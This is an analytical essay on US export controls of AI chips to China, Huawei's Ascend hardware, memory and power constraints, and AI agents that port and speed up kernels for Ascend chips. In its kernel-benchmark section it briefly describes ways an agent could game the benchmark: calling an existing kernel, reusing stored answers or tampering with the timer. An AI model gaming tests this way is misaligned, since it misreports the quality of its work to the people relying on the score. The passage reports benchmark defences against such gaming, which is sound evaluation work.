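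Opponents answered that the H20 would give China a great deal of inference capacity, and therefore more automated research. IFP points out that the H20 uses the same scarce memory and factory capacity as Nvidia's best chips, so when supply is tight, making H20s for China can leave fewer chips for everyone else, including American customers.

Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and by October 2025 they had banned purchases. This weakened the case for sales, because the United States could not keep China dependent on a chip that Chinese companies were not allowed to buy. IFP thought the Chinese government might want to create demand for domestic chips, or might be holding out for the B30A.

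### From the B30A to the H200

In August 2025 President Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a version of its newest chips with 30 to 50 percent less performance. The B30A would have fitted that description, with half the performance of the B300 at half the price. This is a weak restriction because a buyer can link two chips together. IFP estimated that a B30A training cluster would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful B300 cluster. With no exports or smuggling, the United States would get 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026, and B30A sales would reduce that to less than 4 times.

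Trump decided against allowing sales of the B30A to China, but in December 2025 he approved the H200, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. IFP had just estimated that the US would have 21 to 49 times as much compute made in 2026 as China if there were no exports or smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if China could buy H200s without limit.

The argument about Huawei was stronger this time, because Huawei did not plan to match the H200 until late 2027 at the earliest. A good American chip might have won customers whose money and feedback would otherwise have helped Huawei improve. IFP replied that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's supply without replacing Chinese ones. That is convincing as long as Chinese factories limit supply, but less so if they could expand quickly, because losing sales to Nvidia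 might then slow Huawei down.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 is below both limits, the B300 exceeds both, and the B30A exceeds only the TPP limit. Exporters had to show that their sales would not cause shortages for American buyers, and China could receive no more than half as much of a product as customers in the United States.

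Few chips seem to have reached China at first. Chinese customs officials held up the H200, and ChinaTalk could not confirm any orders in the first half of the year. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter it reported on 17 November, as Betz reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). That was about 2 percent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue for the quarter. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would have bought 80,000 H200s, enough to run 260,000 to 380,000 of the AI researchers in the example.

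In the same announcement, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data centre sales out of its forecast. The H200 decision therefore reduced the American lead in 2026 far less than IFP's scenarios of unlimited sales suggested it could.

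### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Nvidia had already begun to limit these rentals on its own. In early November it required its cloud partners to rent at least 51 percent of their capacity to non-Chinese customers, according to Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026). Meanwhile, the black-market price of a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million.

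The new rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any overseas data centre if they know it will provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get one by 17 February 2027 or risk losing access to future chips. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those used by online shops and social media companies.

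Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. American companies building data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

The rule also covers foundries, which make chips for other companies. A foundry must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. It has fewer ways to show this if the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a country to which AI chips can't be exported without a licence. This part of the rule is meant to prevent cases like TSMC's work for the company that acted for Huawei.

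The first effects came quickly. Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Dell and Supermicro told customers in those countries that they could not deliver existing orders. Nanos, Patel and Sherman of the research firm SemiAnalysis report in *No Red Flags* (2026) that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks had paused related loans. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

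The rule's most immediate cost is lost revenue. Critics of tighter controls also expect it to speed up China's move towards self-reliance. For America, renting out chips has an advantage over selling them, because the owner can cut off a customer but can't take back a chip it has sold. But a rented chip runs an AI researcher just as well as an owned one, and Asian data centres are now offering theirs to American customers.

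Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Smuggling is illegal, but they estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At the power use IFP gives for an H200 server, that would be about 1.2 million H200s, near the top of ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips.

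### Limits for training and limits for researchers

The bureau wants to restrict "training or running" advanced models, but its measure of compute is better suited to restricting training. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains that a data centre needs a licence once it provides more than 12 million TPP to the listed companies. About 220 B300s or 760 H200s would reach that limit.

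On the assumptions used earlier, those 220 B300s could run about 1,800 writing copies, while the 760 H200s could run about 3,600. The older H200s can run twice as many copies under the same limit because TPP fully counts the B300's fast 4-bit arithmetic, which does little for writing. Reaching 12 million TPP would take more than 5,000 H20s, which could run about 20,000 copies. The H20 may not count towards the limit at all, because Nvidia designed it to fall below the thresholds that define an advanced chip.

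Automated researchers are also easier to spread out than a training run, because copies of a model can work on separate problems in separate buildings. The rule treats data centres that share work and data as one system and adds up their compute, but a Chinese company could rent 220 B300s from each of 100 unconnected operators. That would give it 22,000 chips and up to 176,000 copies writing at once, without any operator passing the limit. Operators must check who owns and controls their customers, so a scheme of that size would be hard to hide.

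Chinese labs may already be preparing to divide their work in this way. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects them to train more models in China and run more inference abroad. Experiments would still be hard to move because many need a large cluster and depend on throughput.

A limit on throughput still restricts automated research, because AI researchers need to run experiments and to read as well as write, but it is a poor guide to how many of them a country can run. The April 2025 restriction on the H20 and the January 2026 licence terms both counted memory bandwidth, but the November limit on rented compute does not. A rule meant to limit AI researchers would also need to count bandwidth and add up what each customer rents across all its suppliers.

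## Can cheap electricity and more chips make up for weaker ones?

China has enough electricity to run millions of inefficient AI chips, but it cannot yet make that many. Huawei makes up for its weak chips by linking hundreds or thousands of them into one machine. These machines use a lot of power, which China can supply, but most of their chips need a type of memory that Chinese factories still make only in small quantities.

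### Five weak chips for one strong one

In September 2025, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company's strategy was to meet China's demand for compute by building very large machines with whatever chipmaking processes were available in mainland China.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced that year, connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Each Ascend had about a third of a Blackwell's performance, but Huawei used five times as many chips. The memory figures in the table are single-chip specifications from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), multiplied by the number of chips in each system.

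| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Throughput (thousand trillion 16-bit calculations a second) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power | | | 4.1 |

Huawei's machine therefore used about 2.5 times as much power per calculation. Part of the extra power went to 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light so that chips in different racks can exchange data quickly. Nvidia links the chips inside its rack with copper cables, which use less power but only work over short distances. Nvidia announced an optical system with 256 chips in 2022, but dropped it because it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable.

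### The machines of 2026

Huawei said that by September 2026 more than 1,000 clusters of its 910C chips were in use and the next generation had gone on sale, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At full size, the new machine, the Atlas 950, links 8,192 Ascend 950 chips in 160 cabinets. Five cabinets of Nvidia's new Rubin chips can deliver slightly more throughput, according to Peddie in *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super*. *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) reported that the version Huawei planned to exhibit in October had only 1,024 chips.

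Huawei makes two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and suits processing prompts, while the 950DT has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and suits training models and generating answers.

| Chip | Throughput (thousand trillion 4-bit calculations a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 2 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT (due in early 2027) | 4 | 9.6 |
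| Nvidia B300 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35 | 22 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in throughput per chip to grow from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027. The 2027 figure matches a comparison of Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's Ascend 950. But Lockwood reports in *Ascend 910* that Huawei now plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of its original schedule. If Huawei meets that date and can make the chip in volume, the gap will be closer to 9 times.

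The 960DT would also have more memory bandwidth than a B300, based on the figures in ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That makes Huawei more competitive at running AI researchers than at training them.

### Powering the equivalent of a million B300s

A million B300-equivalents is more compute than Pilz and Khan project for China's top five developers combined. A B300 does 4.5 times as many 8-bit calculations per second as an Ascend 950, so Huawei would need 4.5 million Ascend 950s to match a million B300s.

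According to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, a card with the 950PR draws up to 600 watts and reaches 78 percent of the chip's advertised speed. At the same efficiency, a chip running at full speed would draw about 770 watts. If the 950DT also draws that much, 4.5 million of them would use about 3.5 gigawatts. The rest of the servers, the network and the cooling could double that to about 7 gigawatts.

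A B300 draws 1,200 watts, so a million of them would need 2.4 gigawatts with the same allowance. So China would use nearly three times as much power to get the same throughput from Huawei's chips.

A constant load of 7 gigawatts uses 61 terawatt-hours a year. ARI estimates that all Chinese data centres used 140 terawatt-hours in 2024 and American ones between 184 and 231. The new load would be large for the data centre industry, but China as a whole uses about twice as much electricity as the United States.

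China has also added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire American grid has, according to Patel and colleagues. The American grid has roughly 1,200 gigawatts, so China added an average of about 85 gigawatts a year. The 7 gigawatts that the chips would need is about 8 percent of that. Their share of the added electricity would be higher, because solar and wind farms produce much less than their maximum on average, while data centres run all the time. If new capacity produced 40 percent of its maximum, the chips would take about a fifth of the electricity that China adds in an average year. China could supply that, especially if it installed the chips over several years.

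The price of electricity matters much less than having enough of it. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 61 terawatt-hours would cost about $5 billion a year. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a Huawei 950DT and $40,000 for an Nvidia B300, so the Huawei chips would cost $90 billion in total and the Nvidia chips $40 billion. Even if the electricity were free, the savings would take about a decade to cover that $50 billion difference.

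### Making 4.5 million chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Half will be 950PRs, 430,000 will be older 910Cs, and 320,000 will be 950DTs. Together they equal about 390,000 B300s in 8-bit throughput. At that rate, Huawei would need more than two and a half years to make the equivalent of a million B300s.

Huawei could not keep up this rate with Chinese parts alone. It has relied on TSMC dies obtained through an intermediary and on foreign memory, much of it from Samsung in South Korea. Chinese companies built up about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

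Each 950DT needs two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres and four stacks of HBM. A standard silicon wafer has room for about 140 such dies, some of which will be defective. Blablová and Rahman put the yield, the share of dies that work, at less than 50 percent for SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and 90 percent for TSMC. An example in Epoch AI's analysis implies about 35 percent for dies of this size. The table assumes a yield between 35 and 50 percent and ignores losses during final assembly.

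| Needed for 4.5 million 950DTs | Estimated Chinese supply | Time required |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million processor dies, from about 130,000 to 180,000 wafers | Nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month at SMIC in 2025 | 3 to 4 months |
| 18 million stacks of HBM | About 1 million Chinese-made stacks for Huawei in 2026 | 19 years |

SMIC also makes phone chips and processors for other companies, so Huawei could not use all those wafers. Even so, memory is clearly the tighter limit. A single cluster that Huawei has advertised would use more than 500,000 950DTs, which is more than Epoch AI expects the company to make in 2026.

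HBM is hard to make because it requires stacking thin memory dies and connecting them with very little room for error. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce it in volume. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis figures in which the company's HBM capacity grows from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. If capacity grows that fast, Chinese memory alone would support chips equivalent to about 440,000 B300s in 2028. Huawei could avoid HBM altogether by building 950PRs instead, but it would need five to match the memory bandwidth of one B300.

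Some companies have found ways around the ban on HBM sales. According to Patel and colleagues, a Taiwanese firm attached Samsung memory to a cheap processor die and shipped the package to China, a technically legal sale, where buyers could melt the solder and remove the memory. Epoch AI considered an extreme case for 2028 in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese factories. This would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

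### The machines that make the chips

Export controls on chipmaking equipment affect both memory and processors. The most important machines are for lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a wafer. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all of the most advanced ones. China cannot buy them, so SMIC has to use older machines and print the finest patterns in several passes. Each pass takes time and can introduce errors, so the factory produces fewer working chips.

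SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. Until then, Huawei will have to improve its chips mostly by putting more or larger dies in each one, which makes manufacturing failures more likely and more expensive.

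Huawei's other plan is to stack processor dies, starting with phone chips in 2026 and reaching the Ascend line in 2030. Most of the machines that join the dies are not under export controls, so this is one of the few routes to denser chips still open to China. A large AI chip is much harder to stack than a phone chip, because it produces far more heat and is more likely to contain a defect. Nvidia is expected to stack its own processor dies in 2028, with much denser circuits than Huawei's.

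Patel and colleagues warned in 2025 that SMIC and CXMT had received tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment and that outsiders underestimated how quickly they could expand. The tighter equipment controls that IFP recommends would probably have their largest effect on the growth of HBM production, because China has yet to build most of the capacity it would need.

### How fast can Huawei catch up?

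The main forecasts differ on how many chips Huawei will make but agree that it will remain far behind Nvidia. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 Council on Foreign Relations analysis, McGuire forecast that Huawei would make one million AI chips in 2026, or two million in an aggressive case. That would give it less than 3 percent of Nvidia's total computing power, or about 4 percent in the aggressive case. McGuire expected both shares to fall in 2027 because Nvidia was improving its chips so quickly. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips is in the middle of McGuire's range. It equals less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, or at most 6 percent at the upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range.

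In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman reached a conclusion similar to McGuire's, expecting Chinese hardware to stay at least a generation behind. They also found that the gap between the best Chinese and Western chips had fallen from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. That seems more optimistic about China, but they compared 16-bit calculations, and Nvidia has since gained most in 4-bit ones.

Some evidence supports the argument that export controls help Huawei by sending it customers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that Chinese chipmaking sped up as the controls tightened, and that Chinese developers began designing models for domestic chips. But Huawei is already short of chips to sell. Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company postponed its plans to sell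 AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded supply. It did start renting Ascend 950 clusters to customers abroad in late November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026), though that may require few chips.

Forecasts beyond 2028 are much less certain. In an optimistic case for 2030, with 18 times as many wafers going into HBM as at the end of 2026, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s. That is 14 to 20 times its estimated output for 2026, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. As memory becomes easier to get, Huawei's weaker processors will hold it back more.

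### Work that suits many weak chips

Huawei's large clusters are probably better at running AI researchers than at training the models behind them. In a training run, thousands of chips work on one model and have to combine their results repeatedly, so slow connections between some chips delay the rest.

Any chip in an Nvidia rack can exchange data with any other at full speed, but connections between racks are about nine times slower. Huawei connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a full Atlas 950. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but messages between distant ones share connections that can become congested. Good software can keep most traffic local, but Huawei's is still less mature than Nvidia's. Huawei has not published figures showing how well the whole machine performs on a large training run.

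Copies of an AI researcher exchange much less data with each other. In the earlier example, the model and the notes of its twenty copies take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on three of the 96-gigabyte 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. These three chips need fast connections to each other but hardly any to the rest of the cluster.

Larger models may suit Huawei's machines too. Many leading models divide their network into "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. Spreading the experts over many chips gives each chip less to store and fetch. The chips must then exchange many messages, but most are tiny, so a modest connection may be enough.

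On the same assumptions as before, a 950DT could run four copies that only write, or 2.2 that also read ten tokens for each one they write. A B300 could run eight or 5.9. Matching a million B300s would therefore take fewer Huawei chips for this work than for training:

| Use | 950DTs needed to match one million B300s | Power (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Training, by 8-bit throughput | 4.5 million | 7 |
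| AI researchers that read and write | 2.7 million | 4 |
| AI researchers that only write | 2 million | 3 |

Huawei could do even better by using its two versions together. The 320,000 950DTs estimated for 2026 could generate the text for about 1.3 million AI researchers, while fewer than half of that year's 950PRs processed their input. Even chip output equal to a small share of Nvidia's could therefore run a very large research workforce, if none of the chips served customers.

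Small experiments, such as those in TasteVal, would also run on almost any cluster, but experiments close to the size of a leading model are much more like training runs. Chinese laboratories might save their Nvidia chips for these larger experiments. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan a similar division, using Huawei chips for inference and Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman.

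### If America runs short of power

American companies can buy far more chips, but they may struggle to power them all. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million in 2026. If each used only as much power as a B300, they would need about 14 gigawatts, including servers and cooling. All American data centres used an average of 21 to 26 gigawatts in 2024. Many of the new chips will go to other countries, but the rest will still add a great deal to American demand.

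China's central planners can order power stations and data centres to be built together, while American companies depend on private investment and often wait for permits. ARI wants faster approval for power plants and transmission lines, and government sites where companies could start building immediately. IFP also asks Congress to ensure that the country has enough electricity and that companies can build data centres. Some politicians have proposed banning new data centres for AI.

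An American power shortage would have to be severe to cancel the country's lead in compute. If the United States has ten times as much compute as China and half of it sits idle, it still has five times as much available. American companies could also put some of their chips in countries with spare power. When electricity is the limit, efficient chips become more valuable. A gigawatt of B300s provides almost three times as much 8-bit throughput as a gigawatt of Ascend 950s, and Nvidia says Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell.

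The danger for the United States is greater later in the decade. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce chips equivalent to nearly 100 million H100s in 2028. At the B300's efficiency, that year's chips would need more than 100 gigawatts, at least four times what all American data centres used in 2024. If Rubin's improvement holds up in practice, they would need about 20 gigawatts. By then China might have enough memory to use much more of its electricity, so a long American power shortage could let it close part of the gap. China's abundant electricity will make little difference if the United States solves its power problems before China has enough memory.

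## Can AI free Chinese labs from Nvidia's software?

In 2025, AI agents could rarely write working code for Huawei's chips. By late 2026 they could do it reliably for many individual operations, and they had roughly halved the running time of small training programs ported from Nvidia chips to Huawei's. Those programs still take about twice as long on Huawei's chips as on an H100. Better software also only helps China get more out of the chips it has, and doesn't increase its supply.

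### Why Nvidia code does not run on Huawei chips

Researchers usually describe a model in PyTorch, a free programming library, without worrying much about which chip will run it. PyTorch breaks the model into operations, such as matrix multiplications, and runs a kernel for each one. On an Nvidia chip, Nvidia's CUDA platform provides the kernels and the tools for writing new ones. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, appeared in 2019, twelve years after CUDA. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman reported that developers often found CANN unstable and poorly documented.

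A model built from common operations may need few changes to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, because CANN already has kernels for them. A kernel written in CUDA won't run on an Ascend, because the chip has different processing units and a different memory layout. A programmer has to rewrite it, often in Huawei's language, AscendC. That means deciding how to divide the data among the chip's cores, when to move each piece into the small memories beside them, and how to keep the separate units for matrices and simpler arithmetic busy at the same time. The rewrite takes two programs that have to fit together, one on the server's main processor and one on the Ascend, as Pan, Gao and colleagues at Huawei explain in *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026). New models also keep introducing new operations, and Gao, Pan and colleagues argue in *CANN Bench* (2026) that engineers can no longer write kernels by hand fast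 enough to keep up.

Kernels are only part of the problem. A compiler can speed up a model by joining several operations into one, so the chip doesn't have to write every intermediate result to memory and read it back. In *TrainBridge*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured a training program that took 338 seconds on eight H100s without this step and 128 seconds with it. They could not get the whole program to compile on Ascends. Huawei's debugging tools and its library for exchanging data between chips have also had far fewer users than Nvidia's to find and report their faults.

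### Moving a model by hand

Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek to move their training code from CUDA to CANN, according to Blablová and Rahman. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes a smaller job that involved no training. Yu set up two already trained versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips, one to grade other models' answers and one to answer questions about images.

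The standard software for serving models on Ascends needed twelve changes to its source code. Most of the errors came from combining features that worked separately. Some crashed the program, but one corrupted the numbers passed between two groups of chips, and the model kept running with wrong answers. Yu also had to switch off several features meant to increase speed, and add a program that checked the server every 30 seconds and restarted it after a crash. The chips' error codes rarely showed what had gone wrong.

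Both models eventually worked correctly, and the image model matched or beat its reference scores. Yu used one version of the software and had chosen difficult models, so a simpler model would probably need fewer changes.

### One kernel, up to 80 attempts

An AI agent can do some of this work by trial and error. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AscendGYM*, give agents working Ascend kernels and test how much faster they can make them. One of the kernels carries out an operation called AddRMSNorm, which adds two tables of numbers and rescales each row. In the test case, a small Qwen model reads a 32-token prompt, so each table has 32 rows, one per token, and 1,024 columns. If x is a row of the sum, the operation calculates

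y_i = w_i × x_i / √(mean of x² + ε)

where w_i is a weight learned in training and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The agent then works in a loop:

1. **Write.** The agent reads the existing kernel and writes a new version. It might give each core a few rows and keep their sums in the core's own memory, so that the chip never has to send them to main memory and back.
2. **Compile.** The compiler turns the code into instructions for the chip or returns error messages.
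3. **Check.** The new kernel runs on test inputs, and a program compares its output with a reference calculated on an ordinary processor. The two can differ slightly because of rounding. For the 16-bit number format in this example, Gao and colleagues allow an average error of about 0.8 percent.
4. **Measure.** If the output is correct, the kernel runs eight times. The first three runs are warm-ups, and the average of the other five is its score.
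5. **Revise.** The agent uses the errors or timings to write the next version. It can submit up to 80 versions, including failed ones.

The checking step catches subtle mistakes. In an example from *Beyond Experience* (2026), an agent multiplied by the reciprocal of a number instead of dividing by the number. The two are the same in algebra but round differently on a chip, so the agent had to switch to division to match the reference.

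An agent can also get a good score without writing a good kernel. It could call Huawei's existing kernel, reuse stored answers from an earlier run or tamper with the timer. Gao and colleagues try to block all of these methods, and they keep 80 of the 100 test cases for each operation secret.

The AddRMSNorm kernel takes up 8.77 percent of the Qwen model's computing time. Doubling the kernel's speed would cut that computing time by only about 4 percent, so an agent has to improve many kernels to speed up the model much.

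### Correct kernels and fast kernels

Zhang and colleagues collected 48 kernels and have published results for the 17 simplest. About 70 percent of the combinations of model and coding tool they tested averaged a speed-up below 1.2-fold. Claude Opus 5 did best and more than doubled the speed of seven kernels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for all 17 tasks with every coding tool, but its average speed-up was 1.69-fold with OpenAI's tool and only 1.05-fold with Anthropic's. The Chinese model GLM-5.3, also using OpenAI's tool, produced correct kernels for ten tasks. The test did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

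Alibaba reported a much larger gain on its own chip, the Zhenwu M890. Its Qwen3.7-Max model worked for 35 hours without human help and made a kernel ten times as fast. The kernel computes attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. According to The Decoder, the model tested 432 versions and had no documentation or sample code for the chip. Other Chinese models achieved smaller speed-ups on the same task: 7.3-fold for GLM 5.1, 5.0-fold for Kimi K2.6 and 3.3-fold for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to BestHub's *Why Qwen3.7-Max Is Sending Overseas Developers Into a Frenzy*.

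The two experiments had very different starting points. Most of the *AscendGYM* kernels came from Huawei's own library, so engineers had presumably tuned them already. Alibaba describes its baseline as the chip manufacturer's official version, but The Decoder and BestHub describe it as a kernel in Triton, a language designed to work on many kinds of chip. A Triton kernel may run very badly on a new chip, which would leave plenty of room for improvement. Alibaba also tested only one kernel, using its own chip and model.

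Agents have improved most at writing correct kernels from scratch. In *MultiKernelBench* (2025), the best model solved 164 of 855 tasks across Nvidia, Google and Huawei chips, and kernels written in Huawei's AscendC had the most compilation errors. One reason is that models learn from public code, which is much scarcer for chips like Huawei's than for Nvidia's, according to *AscendCraft* (2026). Pan and colleagues cite tests in which a model's first attempt was correct at most 2.1 percent of the time in AscendC, compared with 44 to 53 percent in CUDA.

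Repeated attempts make up for much of this missing experience. In *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* (2026), GPT-5.2's success rate on Ascend kernels rose from 4 to 83 percent when it had 30 attempts and a memory of what had worked before. Many of the correct kernels were still slower than Huawei's standard ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached only 19 percent on the easier tasks with the same help.

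By October 2026, Huawei's own system had passed 98.3 percent of 4,240 hidden tests covering 53 operations. Its kernels were on average 1.33 times as fast as the baseline, according to Pan and colleagues. Writing correct kernels for operations like these is therefore a nearly solved problem, but large speedups over well-tuned kernels are still uncommon.

### From kernels to training runs

A laboratory needs a whole training program to run well, and a fast kernel may contribute little to that. Chen and colleagues used a migration tool to get training programs for H100s running on Huawei's 910C, and then gave AI agents the job of speeding them up. One program trains a small language model to a fixed standard on eight chips:

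| Version | Training time (seconds) | Compared with H100 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 128 | 1.0 |
| 910C, first working version | 563 | 4.4 |
| 910C, after 12 hours of work by an ordinary coding agent | 419 | 3.3 |
| 910C, after 12 hours of work by an agent with Nvidia's version as a guide | 283 | 2.2 |

The last agent could see which steps the compiler had joined or removed on the Nvidia chips, and it looked for similar steps to join or remove in the Ascend program. One of its changes made a single operation five times as fast. Across 27 versions of the training program, the method cut the average training time from 4.0 to 2.0 times that of the H100. The 910C has about 76 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, which would explain a ratio of only about 1.3, so software probably still causes much of the remaining gap.

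This method needs a well-optimised Nvidia version to learn from. A Chinese laboratory that gave up Nvidia chips entirely would not have one for new kinds of model, although Chen and colleagues suggest that agents could store what they have learned and reuse it.

In *ForgeTrain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote entire training programs from scratch, each for one model and one type of chip. The agents first had to reproduce an existing program's results bit for bit. They could then change how the program worked, as long as the model learned equally well. All seven programs, some for H100s and some for Ascends, used their chips 4.7 to 33.2 percent more efficiently than the existing software. *ForgeTrain* tested three of them in long training runs, with models of no more than about a billion weights.

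Leading models are hundreds of times larger and need many servers, so the connections between chips matter much more. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team in Shenzhen further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on a large Ascend machine. The team raised the speed of useful calculation from 11.7 to 34.2 percent of the chips' theoretical maximum. An AI agent optimised some of the kernels, but the team also divided the work among the chips differently and used the servers' ordinary processors. Communication had taken up 52 percent of the chips' working time, so faster calculation alone could hardly have doubled the training speed.

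### Trained on Chinese chips, or only run on them

Most well-known Chinese models were first trained on Nvidia chips. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90 percent were trained on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024, and the company's reasoning model Spark X1 followed a year later. Huawei has also trained models on its own chips, but the runs it had disclosed by mid-2025 used only several thousand of them. DeepSeek had used Nvidia chips for its models until then. If IFP's account of the servers in Thailand is right, Moonshot also trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips.

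The count of 130 models stops at 2024, and a similar count for 2026 could differ. But a model's ability to run on Ascends is not evidence of a change, because its developer may have trained it on other chips. Yu ran one DeepSeek-V4 model on Ascends and the Shenzhen team trained another further, but neither project shows which chips DeepSeek used to train the original models.

Inference has moved to Chinese chips more easily. In *From Experience to Expertise* (2026), the models that wrote and debugged Ascend kernels ran on Ascend 910Cs. A Chinese lab can therefore already do this kind of automated research without Nvidia chips, though probably with weaker models than the American ones that produced the best results.

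### What better software is worth

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 482* that *AscendGYM* could help China narrow the gap between its chips and Western ones, which would weaken the effect of export controls. ChinaTalk's estimates give a rough idea of how much. They are based on the chips' advertised speed, which assumes that software uses all of them equally well. Suppose poor software halves the useful output of China's domestic chips, which make up 904,000 of its 2.8 million H100-equivalents. China would then have the equivalent of only about 2.4 million. Perfect software would recover the missing 450,000, a gain of 19 percent. If the American lead is 10 to 1 by advertised speed, this would reduce the actual lead from about 12 to 1 to 10 to 1.

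Better software would matter more if China had to rely more on its own chips. If Chinese companies lost all the chips they rent abroad, the gain from better software would be 33 percent. But Huawei would still have the same memory shortage, so it would have no more chips to sell. American labs can also use agents to get more from their hardware, as He and colleagues did with H100s, although Nvidia's more mature software probably leaves less room for improvement.

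Finding the improvements would take little compute, however. Claude Opus 5 used about 82 million tokens per kernel in *AscendGYM*. A single Ascend 950 running the 100-billion-weight model from the earlier example could process that many tokens in about nine hours, if nearly all of them were input. Making AddRMSNorm 1.2 times as fast would save about 1.5 percent of the Qwen model's computing time. On a cluster of 10,000 chips running the Qwen model, this would be like adding 150 chips.

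Easier porting also weakens the argument that selling H20s would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If an agent can adapt a training program to Huawei's Ascend chips in a day or so, a company that buys Nvidia chips this year can more easily switch to them next year. It can also switch back, so Huawei would find it harder to keep customers whenever Nvidia chips were available.

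### The engineers who do this work now

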